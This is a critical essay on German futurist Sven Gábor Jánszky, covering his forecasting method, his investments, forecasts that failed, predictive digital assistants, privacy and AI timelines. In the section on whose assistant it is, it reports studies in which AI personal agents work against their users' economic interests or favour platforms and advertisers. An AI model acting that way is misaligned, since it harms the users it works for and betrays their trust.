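# Sven Gábor Jánszky's views on predictive digital assistants and AI risk

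## Who Jánszky is and how he makes forecasts

Sven Gábor Jánszky (born 1973) is a German futurist who advises companies, speaks at their conferences and invests in young technology firms. He heads 2b AHEAD ThinkTank, a commercial forecasting and strategy firm. For years he has told business audiences that software will learn to predict what people need and will make more and more of their decisions. He regards this mainly as an opportunity. The weight his view of artificial intelligence (AI) deserves depends partly on how he makes his forecasts, what he earns from them and how accurate the older ones were.

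Jánszky was a journalist before he became a forecaster. According to recomm's *Sven Gábor Jánszky*, a promotional biography, he became the youngest head of news at ARD, Germany's public broadcasting network, at 23. Unternehmertag, a business conference, introduced him as a journalist and "trendscout" who had also founded a media policy consultancy. The titles of his trend books begin with the year they forecast: *2020 – So leben wir in der Zukunft* (how we will live), *2025 – So arbeiten wir in der Zukunft* (how we will work) and *2030 – Wie viel Mensch verträgt die Zukunft* (how much humanity the future can take). He has given 600 keynotes to more than 180,000 people, by recomm's count.

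Most of the superlatives about him come from people who sell or host his talks. His speaker agency, 5 Sterne Redner, calls 2b AHEAD "Europe's largest future research institute" in *Futurologist Sven Gabor Janszky*. The telecoms company Swisscom makes a similar claim in *Sven Gábor Jánszky, futurologist, on strategies for CEOs*, its report on a 2023 event, but gives no staff count or turnover figure that would allow a comparison.

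### Interviews and backcasting

Jánszky described his method to Wagner in *A look into the future*, an interview for the Akademische Gesellschaft, a German association for management and communication. The interview is undated, but it probably dates from around November 2022, when a contractor announced a government contract that Jánszky describes as "just" awarded.

Jánszky calls futures research "a serious scientific discipline" and confines it to roughly the next ten years. Over that period, he argues, developments in a field follow causal chains, so if this happens today, that will happen tomorrow. To find these chains, his firm first picks people whose decisions will influence the future more than other people's, such as politicians and heads of strategy or technology at large companies. It interviews them in depth, combines their predictions into a single picture, and asks the same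 people to reassess it. The firm repeats this until it has what he considers the most likely future.

Jánszky's method resembles the Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. A good Delphi study reports how many experts took part, how many rounds there were and how much the experts still disagreed at the end. Jánszky gave Wagner none of these details. Without them, nobody outside the firm can tell whether nearly all the interviewees shared a forecast or only a bare majority did.

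Jánszky's choice of interviewees follows from his view of who makes the future. In 2b AHEAD's *2030 So arbeiten wir in der Zukunft*, the slides for one of his talks, he contrasts "poets and thinkers" with "technology decision-makers" and asks which group determines reality. On another slide, he asks whether anyone can predict the future, next to a figure of 1,500 international strategy, innovation and technology chiefs.

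A technology chief knows what the company has budgeted for, and a few hundred such people know more than most outsiders about where their industries are heading. But a budget is a plan, and the people who made it have reasons to believe in it. Showing them one another's answers tends to bring the answers closer together without adding evidence from outside the group. If they share a mistake, the second round will probably preserve it.

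The metaverse (a virtual world that people enter through headsets) may turn out to be such a mistake. At the Swisscom event in 2023, Jánszky named it as a key technology of 2030 that all large companies would use. 2030 is still four years away, but his later slides, which list coming technologies year by year up to 2035, no longer include the metaverse.

Interviews of this kind also can't show whether a future would be good, and Jánszky doesn't claim they can. When Swisscom asked him about ethics and morality, he replied, "I'm paid for probabilities, not ethics." That division of labour would be reasonable if he only estimated probabilities, but he also tells companies what to do about them.

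He does this through backcasting, which means planning backwards from a future date. He says most companies start from their present position and ask what to do in the next six months. He wants them to start with the forecast for their industry in ten years' time and work out which products they would ideally offer then, to whom and at what price. Next they ask what must happen in the last six months of the ten years for them to get there, and work back to the present. He told Wagner, for example, that a company that knows there will be a quantum computer in Hamburg in five years should start training its employees now, because its competitors will.

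Other futurists use "backcasting" to mean something more open-ended. Hernandez (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, interviewed the medical futurist Bertalan Meskó, who treats it as one of several ways to explore possible futures and wants health care leaders to ask what kind of future they would like to build. Jánszky takes the future he has forecast as given and advises companies to find a profitable place in it. This advice can also influence later forecasts, because companies that follow it will invest in the technologies he predicted, and their executives will then report those investments to the next interviewer.

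### The quarrel over trend research

German scholars were arguing about trend research well before Jánszky made the forecasts discussed here. The sociologist Pfadenhauer (2004) reviewed the criticism in *Wie forschen Trendforscher?* and found two camps of critics.

Holger Rust, a social scientist, criticized trend researchers as unscientific. He compared their old predictions with what had happened and found them trivial. He accused them of taking whatever they could use from science without regard to where it came from. Their books didn't disclose in detail who had evaluated the material or how, so he concluded that they were still relying on intuition and speculation. Franz Liebl, a business studiesscholar, thought it was possible to diagnose present trends but not to forecast them. He thought trend researchers had started claiming they could predict because their corporate clients expected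 it.

Pfadenhauer objected that Rust had relied on bestsellers and newspaper columns, which are largely advertising and reveal little about how trend researchers work for a client. She proposed observing that work instead. She also argued that it is a mistake to judge research meant to be useful to a business by academic standards alone. She answered the charge of failed predictions by noting that many trend researchers only claim to describe changes under way now.

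Her first two points are a partial defence of Jánszky, since his talks and interviews are publicity too, and the studies his clients buy may well document what the talks leave out. The third is no defence, because he presents himself as a scientist who makes forecasts for the next ten years. Liebl's objection therefore applies to him directly, and so does Rust's method of checking old predictions against events. Jánszky told the Swisscom audience that "there is no truth in futures research", but also that the forecasts are "on target", which is a strong claim and the only one of the two that can be checked.

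### Money in the forecasts

Jánszky earns money from his work on the future in several ways. He sells speeches, and his firm sells related strategy advice. In *New trendsetting website of Global Topspeaker Sven Gabor Janszky*, the agency 5 Sterne Redner describes his lectures as the starting point for change in many companies and itself as the only place to book his strategy recommendations. His slides also show a ventures company and three investment funds. Their holdings include X-Therma, which works on freezing organs for transplant, Neurovigil, which works on links between brains and computers, and Universal Quantum, a British builder of quantum computers.

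The roles overlap. Winfried Hensinger, a founder of Universal Quantum, appears on a slide of experts shown with the question of whether anyone can predict the future. A few slides later, his company appears among the holdings. Towards the end of the talk, Jánszky tells the audience to connect with growth. Under that heading he brings up Universal Quantum, X-Therma and Neurovigil again, and gives Neurovigil's valuation as six billion dollars.

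He makes no secret of any of this, and in fact he offers it as a reason to believe him. Trust no futurist, one slide reads, who doesn't invest his own money in his own forecasts. The argument has some force. A commentator who gets the future wrong usually loses nothing by it, while an investor can lose the stake. (How large his own stake is, as opposed to other people's money in the funds, the slides don't show.)

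None of Jánszky's listed holdings would obviously gain if a technology came late or did harm. A start-up's shareholders gain when its technology arrives, and can gain much earlier if enough people come to believe that it will, because later investors then pay more for the shares. The slides mark three exits and one stock market listing among the holdings, so some of these bets have evidently paid out or have a market price already. Venture funds also expect a few successes to pay for many failures, so even an excellent return would not show that most of the forecasts behind it were right. Jánszky's investments don't prove that he slants his forecasts, but they give him a financial interest in optimistic ones, and his record is a better guide to his accuracy than they are.

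### Two forecasts that have come due

The interview with Wagner contains two predictions precise enough to check. In the first, Jánszky said the German labour market would have 6.5 million fewer people in 2025 than in 2015, leaving about 5 million positions unfilled. He described "a world of full employment" in which a headhunter would ring anyone with a halfway decent education every two weeks.

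The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), part of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, surveys employers about their vacancies each quarter. IAB-Forum gives 1.18 million for the first quarter of 2025, 1.06 million for the second and 1.03 million for the third. These figures are between a fifth and a quarter of Jánszky's forecast. Vacancies had already been falling, and IAB counted 1.4 million at the end of 2024, 19 percent fewer than a year earlier. Germany didn't reach full employment either. Pappelbaum (2026), in *Arbeitsmarkt zum Jahresende unter Druck*, reports labour ministry figures of 2.908 million unemployed people in December 2025, a rate of 6.2 percent.

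He was right that Germany would be short of some kinds of worker. The *Jahresrueckblick 2025* (2026) from KOFA, a research centre on skilled labour, puts the skills gap for the year at about 369,500, the number of vacancies for which the country had no suitably qualified unemployed person. But this is a stricter measure of shortage than the vacancy count, and his figure looks less accurate against it.

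The weak step seems to be the inference that fewer workers will mean empty posts. It holds only if employers still want nearly as many people as before and almost nobody replaces those who retire. But IAB described employers' demand for staff in late 2025 as weak. Jánszky himself had pointed to one way of closing the gap in Invest in Saxony-Anhalt's *Trend researcher Sven Gárbor Jánszky predicts that the world of work* (2010), where he said that people would have to work to a later age.

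His second prediction was that a start-up in his group would build Germany's first scalable quantum computer in Hamburg by 2026. "That is technologically possible, and we will do it," he told Wagner. The start-up was evidently Universal Quantum, a spin-out from the University of Sussex. Ingall (2022), in *German government tasks Sussex spin-out with building a powerful quantum computer*, reported that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) would pay the company €67 million for four years of work. DLR also commissioned a rival consortium, Qudora Technologies and NXP Semiconductors, to build a prototype of at least 50 qubits, the basic units of information in a quantum computer (DLR, 2022).

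Universal Quantum had to deliver two machines to DLR. According to DLR's *Toccata*, the first was to have at least 50 qubits, and the project's term ended on 30 November 2026. No one appears to have announced that the machine is finished, and DLR's *Ion traps* still presents it as an aim. The second machine links several chips, and its project runs to 31 December 2026. DLR's *Legato* sets a minimum of two linked modules with ten qubits each, in a design that could grow to at least 100 qubits. By December 2025, according to the poster DLR's *Legato* (2025), the target was "20+ qubits" from two modules, so the builders were aiming for the minimum.

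The forecast technically has a few weeks left, and slow progress is normal in this field. DLR's *XQ1i* reports that the first demonstrators to pass DLR's acceptance tests had four qubits each and came from other companies. More importantly, on-time delivery would have changed little for Jánszky's clients. He had told Wagner that a quantum computer could handle a simulation of train movements all over Europe, but Toccata is a 50-qubit prototype, and DLR expects future applications to need millions of qubits. A company that began training its staff in 2022 because a quantum computer was coming to Hamburg would have trained them for a research device. In his later slides, Jánszky dates quantum computers "from 2028".

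Many of his other forecasts have no calendar year, which makes them hard to prove wrong. He told Wagner that genetic analysis would reach the mass market within two years, medical food (personalised nutrition meant to keep people healthy) in five, cell rejuvenation in ten, replacement organs in fifteen and affordable gene repair in thirty. The slides must date from 2024 or later, because they show Sora, the video generator that OpenAI unveiled that year. They put genetic analysis two to three years away and leave the other four waiting times unchanged.

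## Predictive assistants in his forecasts before ChatGPT

Jánszky gave dates for some of his early forecasts about predictive assistants. A predictive assistant is software that works out from people's data what they need, and recommends something or acts before they ask. Expert Marketplace's *Trend researcher Sven G. Jánszky in an interview*, from 2015, includes a forecast about Watson, the IBM computer that beat human contestants on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He said that by 2020 Watson would have the size and price of a smartphone and would answer most questions better than any human. No phone did that in 2020. At about the same time, he told the magazine CHEFINFO, in an interview that appears in Expert Marketplace's *Marketplace of Emotions*, that within ten years people would have a digital assistant for every area of life, and that it would answer questions better than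 a human expert.

The CHEFINFO forecast has proved more accurate. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of personal AI agents, describes systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that users connect to their email, calendars, bank accounts and purchase histories and then ask to book travel or choose insurance. Each system does many jobs, whereas Jánszky expected a separate assistant for each job, but the work is much like what he predicted.

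Jánszky described predictive assistants at length before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in *2030* (a German handout for people who had heard his keynote, not the trend book of the same name). The handout is undated, but it mentions 18 years of work by his institute, which suggests about 2020. Parts of it must be older, because in one passage he forecasts how people will shop in 2020, and in another he names the iPhone's barcode scanner as a forerunner of what was to come.

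### Thirty assistants and a grandfather

Jánszky guesses that by 2030 a phone will hold about 30 assistants, one each for finance, health, career, child-rearing, holidays, food, fashion, culture and so on. He predicts that each will give better advice in its field than human experts do today, so people will make better decisions. He offers no evidence for the comparison and doesn't say what would count as better advice.

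In Jánszky's account, an assistant uses past data to build a lasting profile of how its owner "ticks". Because needs change from moment to moment, it adds data about the present situation, collected by many different devices. It uses both to forecast what the owner needs now and makes a recommendation based on that forecast.

A hypothetical customer, for example, runs three times a week. Her profile contains her shoe size, her usual budget and the brands she has returned. Her watch shows that she has been running more slowly and landing unevenly, and her calendar shows a race in three weeks. The software predicts that she will want new shoes with more support, in time to break them in before the race. Before she has searched for anything, it compares the shops, recommends one pair at one price, and perhaps orders it.

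Jánszky calls a recommendation "individual" if it only differs from one customer to the next, and "adaptive" if it also changes with the customer's situation. He expects products to become adaptive too, changing with their users' circumstances even in ways their makers didn't plan for. His examples include car makers' plans to sell mobility as a service, a first adaptive phone tariff and, more ambitiously, a kitchen machine that uses live data from its owner's body to turn every meal into medical food.

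One assistant in the handout is the "Opa-Bot", or grandfather bot, which keeps telephoning a granddaughter after her grandfather has died. Jánszky ranks it among the most sought-after technologies in his book *2030*, but cites no survey or sales figure. He doesn't explain how anyone would build it, saying only that assistants in 2030 will use human speech and adjust to their owner's knowledge and sense of humour. Presumably the software would learn from the grandfather's messages and recordings and predict what he would have said. The shoe software can learn from its mistakes when the runner sends a pair back, but the grandfather can't correct the bot.

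### The three-step rule

Jánszky bases these forecasts on what he calls a simple rule in three steps: "Everything that can be measured will be measured", "everything that is measured can be predicted", and "everything that can be predicted can be improved". He thinks this means the death of gut feeling. He argues that intuition consists of experiences stored in the subconscious, which are data points, and that computers collect more of those and calculate with them more exactly. He doesn't like the conclusion, because he is proud of his own gut feeling, but he can bear it if something better replaces intuition and people keep control of the process.

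The claim about measurement is plausible as a tendency but too strong as a law, because measuring costs money and people sometimes refuse. *Decoding Digital Marketing* (2018), from the Swiss think tank W.I.R.E., argued that companies won't necessarily digitise everything they can, and that data have value only if they are useful to customers or society.

A larger difficulty is that an assistant can't directly record what people want, only what they do. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a reliable work laptop. The agent might buy the cheapest one with decent reviews and miss preferences the user never mentioned, such as weight or appearance.

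Jánszky has given a counterexample to the claim that whatever is measured can be predicted. In a conversation, apparently from 2017, that Becker and Sohn (2024) published, he said that the causal chains his method relies on exist in technology and business, but not (or not yet) in politics, sport or gambling. Sport and gambling are among the most thoroughly recorded activities, but even years of records of every spin of a roulette wheel don't help a casino predict the next one. Jánszky was describing his own method, which uses interviews, and software may well be better at forecasting elections or football. If it is, that is because the data contain a pattern, which collecting data doesn't guarantee.

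The step from prediction to improvement is the weakest. Suppose that pupils pass an exam only if they can see the board and follow the algebra. Half the class can see the board and half can follow the algebra, independently of each other, and the teacher can give each pupil glasses or extra lessons, but not both. A mock exam predicts the result perfectly but doesn't show why a pupil failed, so the teacher has to guess. This helps a third of the failing pupils, and half the class ends up passing. An eye test predicts the result correctly only three times in four, but it lets the teacher give glasses to those who can't see and lessons to the rest, and three quarters of the class pass.

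The class is invented, but *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) proved a general result for a simplified model in which every condition is either true or false. In that model, the best measurement for predicting an outcome is almost never the best one for improving it.

In medicine, accurate predictions can lead to wrong treatment advice. According to *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), prediction models commonly give blood-pressure drugs an effect opposite to their real one, probably because doctors prescribe them to people already at higher risk, so taking them is associated with illness. Software that used such a model to give advice would recommend that patients stop taking the drugs. The paper proposes using one component for the initial prediction and another for the effects of changing the treatment.

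More data wouldn't remove the problem. *From algorithms to action* (2022), which discusses prediction models in cancer care, argues that an accurate model may be useless for choosing a treatment, because that choice depends on cause and effect. It adds that larger datasets and more flexible algorithms don't solve this. This counts directly against Jánszky's case for the computer, which is that it has more data points.

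For small purchases the gap hardly matters. If software correctly predicts that someone will enjoy a film, it only has to show them the film. A large retailer can also run experiments, making different offers to similar customers to see what effect each has. Health, careers and child-rearing, which are all on Jánszky's list of thirty, are harder because experiments there are slow and sometimes unethical.

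Even when software can correctly predict what an action will cause, someone has to decide whether the result is an improvement, and Jánszky's rule doesn't specify who does the improving. *From algorithms to action* points out that two patients with the same forecast may choose different treatments because they value different things. In business and politics, the forecaster and the person whose behaviour is forecast may want different things. 5 Sterne Redner's *Futurologist Sven G. Janszky chairs the 16th Future Congress*, apparently from 2017, advertised a talk by another speaker, Michael Carl, on "Predictive Politics", the use in election campaigns of systems that deduce what voters really want. A campaign that uses such systems well improves its own result, but the voters may not be better off.

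### From experts to filters

Jánszky predicts that people will have access to every offer and every piece of information, which is more than anyone can cope with, so they will look for filters. Teachers, newspaper editors, estate agents, travel guides and brands have always filled this role, and they earned their living by knowing more than their customers or knowing it sooner. Once software filters better than they do, he expects what he calls a devaluation of expertise, with sales staff reduced to working as cashiers, teachers to reading aloud, tour guides to waving umbrellas and estate agents to unlocking doors.

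This is partly right, since price comparison sites and customer reviews had already taken away part of the sales assistant's advantage. But most experts do more than pass on information. Jánszky expects heating installers, for example, to lose out when customers order a particular boiler because of an online recommendation. An installer who notices that the boiler doesn't suit the house still has knowledge that the customer didn't get from a phone, and is also responsible if the boiler breaks down.

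Jánszky also compares future software with today's experts, although future experts will have the software too. He took this possibility more seriously in the conversation with Becker and Sohn. He said that the chess champion Garry Kasparov, after losing to the computer Deep Blue, had teamed up with a chess computer, and that such teams were still beating the best machines because the computer recognised patterns and a trained human could break them. He saw no sign that this advantage was safe, since a second machine might also learn to break patterns. This view of human judgement is still more careful than the handout's, which reduces intuition to stored data points.

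Jánszky expects buyers to become passive. Active people can already find an offer that suits them, he writes, and the charm of the new world is that everyone else can stay a couch potato and get one too. Buyers will come to trust their assistants' recommendations more than their own searches. Advertisers will lose the "steerable" mass of buyers, because each assistant draws up its own shopping list. But he says the much-quoted power of the masses becomes a "power of the filters" rather than passing to the buyers, and he compares this to an airline pilot being replaced by an autopilot rather than by a citizen pilot.

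The owner of a filter can steer people one at a time and doesn't need a mass of them. *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur*, a public appeal by Helbing, Frey and colleagues, centres on this point. It warns that companies and governments could control citizens remotely by combining large collections of data with nudging, which means arranging choices so that people tend to pick a particular one.

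Jánszky thinks the filters' influence has a limit. He expects the middle of most markets to disappear, leaving two segments. In what he calls the economy segment, customers weigh price against quality, even for very expensive goods, and let their assistants do the calculation. In the premium segment, customers buy things to show who they are, for example that they are especially green, sporty or thrifty, and deliberately switch their assistants off.

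It isn't clear why they would. His list of areas with an assistant includes fashion and culture, where people express their identity more than almost anywhere else. He also says that the number of identities is limited, which should make them easier for software to learn. If the runner buys the shoes that everyone in her club wears, her purchase history will show that as clearly as it would show a taste for bargains.

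### Whose assistant it is

Under the heading "Who even wants this?", Jánszky says that the dominant IT companies and their challengers drive digitalisation: "They want to make money. It's that simple." Trends, he says, don't arise because people wish for them or because somebody wants to improve the world. He thinks the public will go along and hand over its data in return for a promise that the assistants will make a complicated world manageable.

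Jánszky predicts that the most powerful company in the market will then be the one customers trust most to manage their data and install assistants on their phones. He tells his business audience that brand loyalty will count for less once software calculates what is useful, so "you must get power over the assistant". For now, an app on a customer's phone at least keeps a competitor from taking that place. He advises companies to earn trust by always being available, sharing customers' joys and sorrows, and occasionally surprising them with a small kindness, but none of this ensures that a company sells customers the right product.

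Someone who recommends shoes on behalf of the buyer shouldn't be controlled by the seller. Jánszky doesn't discuss this conflict in connection with assistants, although he knows it from other industries. He lists ten signs that an industry is ripe for a newcomer to break its rules, including markets that run on commission instead of fees, and three-way relationships between seller, user and payer. A free assistant that earned commission from shoe shops would show both signs.

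He also believes that digitalisation ends the old imbalance in which sellers know more than buyers. It may only shift the advantage to companies that run personal agents. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* observes that a personal agent holds a fuller profile of its user than any single platform does, because it draws on the user's history across many platforms. A company that runs the agent and keeps the data can know the customer, the available offers and the commission on each, while the customer sees only a recommendation.

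The law may not help the customer much. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a guardian, has a duty to act in someone else's interest. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that conversational assistants have no such duty to their users and could favour an advertiser without the user knowing.

Jánszky's trust argument gives companies a reason to behave, since a customer who feels cheated can leave, but the customer has to notice first. A slant in years of advice is much harder to see than a bad price, which the runner can check in a minute. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that long-term users can't reliably tell whether an assistant's answers serve them or the developer's interest in keeping them engaged, because each answer may look helpful by itself. Customers also need another provider to switch to, and when Becker and Sohn discussed the concentration of power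 in AI with Jánszky, he counted only four or five interesting players, among them Google, IBM and Microsoft.

*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that a platform that pursues advertising revenue or sales can't also be a trusted agent for its users. It proposes that people control their own agents, which would keep sensitive data on the user's side and share as little as possible.

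But ownership alone doesn't guarantee a faithful assistant. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 AI models as personal agents for invented users dealing with a platform that had different aims. The agents had the most trouble with the platform's requests for data and the users' own rules about consent, and less with how the platform ranked its options. A simple program with fixed rules did better than the models, and neither a checklist nor a firewall closed more than a small part of the gap.

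*Et Tu, Brute?* tested agents that read a user's inbox and profile before searching a database. These agents could act against the user's economic interest even when instructed to serve it. In one flight example, an agent that knew nothing about the user picked a $91 economy ticket. The experiment gives a direct reason to doubt Jánszky's consistent assumption that an assistant gives better advice when it has more data about its owner.

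### The off switch and the delete-all button

Because an assistant can't serve owners who withhold their data, Jánszky criticized the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), when it came into force in 2018. He called it outdated from the start and said that people would want to share their data in future, not keep it secret, according to 5 Sterne Redner's *Sven Gabor Janszky publishes new trend analysis on data privacy*. In the title of his analysis, he asked whether data privacy would become "antisocial". He argued in 5 Sterne Redner's *Press Releases* that politicians should stop making it easier for citizens to conceal data and should let them share it while keeping control over it.

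In the handout, Jánszky attributes the older attitude to the Cold War, when people feared the Eastern bloc, American power and their own governments. He says this fear has been fading for 20 years, and that most people now find sharing their data more useful than threatening. He argues that to remain sovereign, they need to be able to view, change and delete the data at any time with a few clicks. He expects the most important controls to be an on/off switch and a "Delete-all-data" button.

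The GDPR already gives people the right to see and correct the data a company holds about them and, under certain conditions, to have the company erase it. Jánszky's proposal would make these rights easier to use. But the GDPR also requires companies to collect no more data than they need for a stated purpose, and he sees little value in that requirement because his assistants work better the more data they collect.

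Customers' willingness is also not the only consideration. Rehak (2025), a researcher at Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, argues that the name "data protection" is misleading, because it protects people and society from the consequences of data processing rather than protecting the data. Those consequences can change after the customer has agreed. At a Berlin discussion reported in heise online's *European Data Protection Day* (January 2026), experts described anonymised data as fragile and warned that things become precarious when the political situation shifts. If fear of the state has faded, it can return, and by then companies may have held the data for years.

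The delete-all button also doesn't remove everything the company may know about the runner. Suppose she presses it and the company erases her purchases, running times and calendar. Its software may already have concluded that she probably has a bad knee and will pay more just before a race. She never supplied that conclusion, and the company may have passed it on to a shop or an insurer. Her data may also have helped train a model, and removing one person's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting a file. Even if the company undid all this, it could still guess things about her from the records of similar runners, which she can't delete.

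Jánszky speaks only of data that people have released and doesn't say whether the button would also cover conclusions that software draws from that data. A company could easily erase the label about the knee if it kept track of such labels, so part of this gap depends on how the system is designed. The grandfather bot is a harder case because the man whose words it imitates is dead. He can't press the button, and the GDPR doesn't cover dead people's data.

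Jánszky had already discussed an off switch in the Expert Marketplace interview, where he told CHEFINFO that he wouldn't speak of outside control as long as people know about the switch and use it. But the future customers he describes are couch potatoes who trust their assistants more than their own searches, and they seem unlikely to use it often. They would also lose more by switching off than people do now. If sales staff have become cashiers and estate agents only unlock doors, a customer without an assistant has hardly anyone to ask.

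## What he has said about AI since ChatGPT

Jánszky's fullest dated statement on AI since the release of ChatGPT is an April 2025 interview, *The Future of AI and Digitalisation* (2025), published by the software company d.velop when he was about to speak at its conference. No dated interview or talk from 2026 seems to be publicly available, so he may have changed his mind since.

### From language to the whole economy

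Jánszky expects AI to reach every industry, but at different times. Until about 2030, he expects it to mainly affect work that depends on language, because AI has learned to speak and write faster than people and sometimes better. He calls language the operating system of humans and points out that politics, buying and education all depend on it. That description would include almost every industry in this first period, so he presumably means jobs that consist mostly of speaking or writing, such as customer service.

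He says AI will remain an assistance system in these first five years, and people will make the decisions. He makes an exception for self-driving cars, which he says only control a machine to prevent accidents and don't decide strategic questions for a company or a person.

He cites a study by his own firm on how companies will make decisions in 2035. People will still make them, but always with a hint, advice or analysis from AI. Consultants will advise the AI instead of the manager, giving it their forecasts to use in preparing decisions. He expects AI to take over more and more decisions itself from 2035 "or even later". Around 2040, he says, it could control the fundamental processes of the economy and society. He imagines billions of separate AI systems running production, which would no longer need people.

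The idea about consultants deserves more attention than he gives it. A manager who hears a forecast from Jánszky can ask where it came from and discount it, but may not know which forecasts contributed to a recommendation from a system that has absorbed those of 2b AHEAD and a dozen other firms, or even that any did. A wrong forecast, about the metaverse for example, could influence hundreds of decisions before anyone traces the mistake.

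Jánszky compares AI with the pocket calculator to show how ordinary it will become. Teachers' associations once demonstrated against calculators in schools, and now everyone carries one on their phone and hardly ever uses it. He's probably right that people will stop noticing AI, but the calculator is an odd model for the AI he predicts. People rarely use a calculator, and it does nothing until someone enters a sum, whereas he expects AI to have a part in every company decision by 2035 and to run the economy in 2040.

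He expects large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) to move on from words to molecules, and scientists already use such models to develop new proteins. Citing experts his institute talks to, he also says that the years from 2030 to 2035 will bring completely new materials, including new elements in the periodic table. The claim about new elements is a plain scientific mistake. A molecule is an arrangement of atoms, and software can propose arrangements that nobody has tried. But the number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is, and physicists create new elements by firing nuclei at each other in accelerators. New materials don't require new elements, so the mistake doesn't undermine the rest of his forecast.

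### Does AI only assist until 2030?

In 2023, according to Swisscom's *As a CEO, you have to decide whether to just survive*, Jánszky said that in 2030 chief executives would still have the last word "in many companies", which implies that in some they would not. He expected that AI would already have analysed most decisions and recommended an answer, and he was curious whether executives would have the courage to go against it. Two years later he told d.velop that people would decide until 2030, this time without limiting the claim to "many companies", and he moved his date for AI being involved in every decision to 2035. He seems to have become slightly more cautious on this point while AI was improving quickly.

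In TUM's *Stephan Günnemann in a BR interview on AI agents*, Günnemann, a professor of machine learning at the Technical University of Munich, distinguishes AI agents from assistants by their autonomy. He says an agent gets a goal, then plans the steps and carries them out, while an assistant such as ChatGPT provides information and leaves the steps to the user. ChatGPT's maker now sells agents too, so one product can be both. BR interviewed him because one of Japan's ten largest corporations had decided to have AI take over programming tasks.

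Jánszky's forecast already looks too slow for programming. In late 2026 the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The programmer decides what she wants and whether to accept the result, and the agent makes the many decisions in between, such as which files to change and what to do when a test fails.

Jánszky could correctly reply that these aren't strategic decisions, but he discusses only strategy and the control of machines. Most decisions in a company are about other things, such as which customer to call first, whether to query an invoice or how large a discount to offer. Agents can take over much of this work while the chief executive keeps the last word on strategy.

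In Jánszky's slides, 2b AHEAD presents a health company with 25 employees that had tested AI tools for nine months without result. Seven months after it changed course, it had linked 62 AI agents, and 60 percent of the company was "on AI". Jánszky puts this under the heading "predictive economy today". The slides don't show what the agents do, and some may only draft emails for a person to send. If the agents do more than that, the company has already gone beyond the assistance he forecast until 2030.

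On the same slide, Jánszky credits the company with "500%" in winning customers but gives no starting figure. On another, he shows a consultant with a return on investment above 100 after six months, without saying whether that means 100 percent or 100 times the investment. He also tells managers that their team lacks competence if it isn't yet aiming to raise output to 300 percent, and a few slides later he offers a free webinar on AI strategy.

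He misreports the best-known example in the talk. The slide says that in 2023 AI handled 2.3 million customer queries at the payments company Klarna, two thirds of the total, and that Klarna dismissed 700 employees. Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled that number and share of queries in its first month, and was doing work equivalent to that of 700 full-time staff. It did not say that it had dismissed 700 people.

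The slides also assign technologies to specific years: "cognitive agents" to 2025, humanoid robots to 2026, personal AI to 2027, industry models to 2028 and links between brains and computers to 2035. Agents did spread in 2025. The prediction "2026: humanoid robots" is harder to assess because it could mean a prototype, a factory trial or widespread use in homes.

An undated congress programme from 2b AHEAD includes a talk on personal AI by Rob LoCascio, the founder of Eternos, about how people will "live on with digital doppelgangers". Eternos is thus a company working on the idea behind the grandfather bot in Jánszky's earlier keynote. Other sessions cover what comes after ChatGPT, how AI is revolutionising sales and how to win a million customers on the first day. One is about AI and warfare, but no session title mentions the safety or control of AI.

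"AI assists and people decide" is still a fair description of the average workplace. According to Egger's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt*, a paper for the research network of Austria's public employment service, several studies agree that often only about a tenth of a company's workers use AI intensively, and that they account for most of the productivity gains. The average can hide large differences, since these workers may be handing over whole tasks while their colleagues occasionally ask for a summary. More than three years remain until 2030, and the forecast will hold only if those colleagues don't start using AI as intensively.

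### The end of full employment moves forward

In the handout for his earlier keynote, Jánszky wrote that by 2030 Germany would have had full employment for five years, and that people would be preparing for computers to "finally" take work off their hands in about 2045. In 2025 he told d.velop that from 2035 there would no longer be enough paid work for everyone. He didn't mention the 2045 date or explain the change. He probably changed his forecast because AI learned to handle language sooner than he had expected.

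He may have moved the date forward by only five years, not ten, because too little paid work for everyone is a milder condition than computers taking over work altogether. The closest match to a full takeover in the newer timeline is 2040, when AI could run production without people.

Jánszky had forecast that full employment would arrive by 2025. It hadn't, and he now expected it in the coming decade, with five to six million unfilled positions. He had once expected it to last about twenty years, but his later forecasts imply that it will be over by 2035.

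He bases the forecast on baby boomers retiring and AI taking over more and more tasks. He says that more than twice as many people leave the German workforce each year as enter it. Until 2035, he expects the retirements to have the larger effect, so Germans will be glad of the help from AI. By then the boomers will all have retired and the numbers leaving and entering the workforce will balance, and he says technology will "inevitably" cause mass unemployment.

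But a shortage that has built up over ten years doesn't end when the number of people starting work each year matches the number retiring. Suppose that in 2034 Germany has 45 million jobs and 40 million workers, which leaves the five million posts empty that he predicts. If the two numbers match in 2035, there are still 40 million workers and five million empty posts. AI would have to remove more than five million jobs before there were fewer jobs than workers. For three million people to be unemployed for lack of jobs, it would have to remove eight million, more than a sixth of the total.

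AI might do that, especially if it improves as fast as Jánszky expects. But then the date would depend mainly on the speed of automation, which he doesn't estimate, and little on when the retirement wave ends. Faster automation could also bring mass unemployment well before 2035, in which case the decade of full employment would never happen.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) includes such a future among its scenarios for 2030. In "The Age of Displacement", AI agents take over key processes, companies replace workers faster than schools and training can respond, and unemployment spikes. In a more hopeful scenario, many jobs also disappear, but new occupations grow quickly, partly because people direct groups of machines. The Forum presents these as possibilities without saying which is most likely, while Jánszky, who sells forecasts of the most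 likely future, predicts a single sequence of events.

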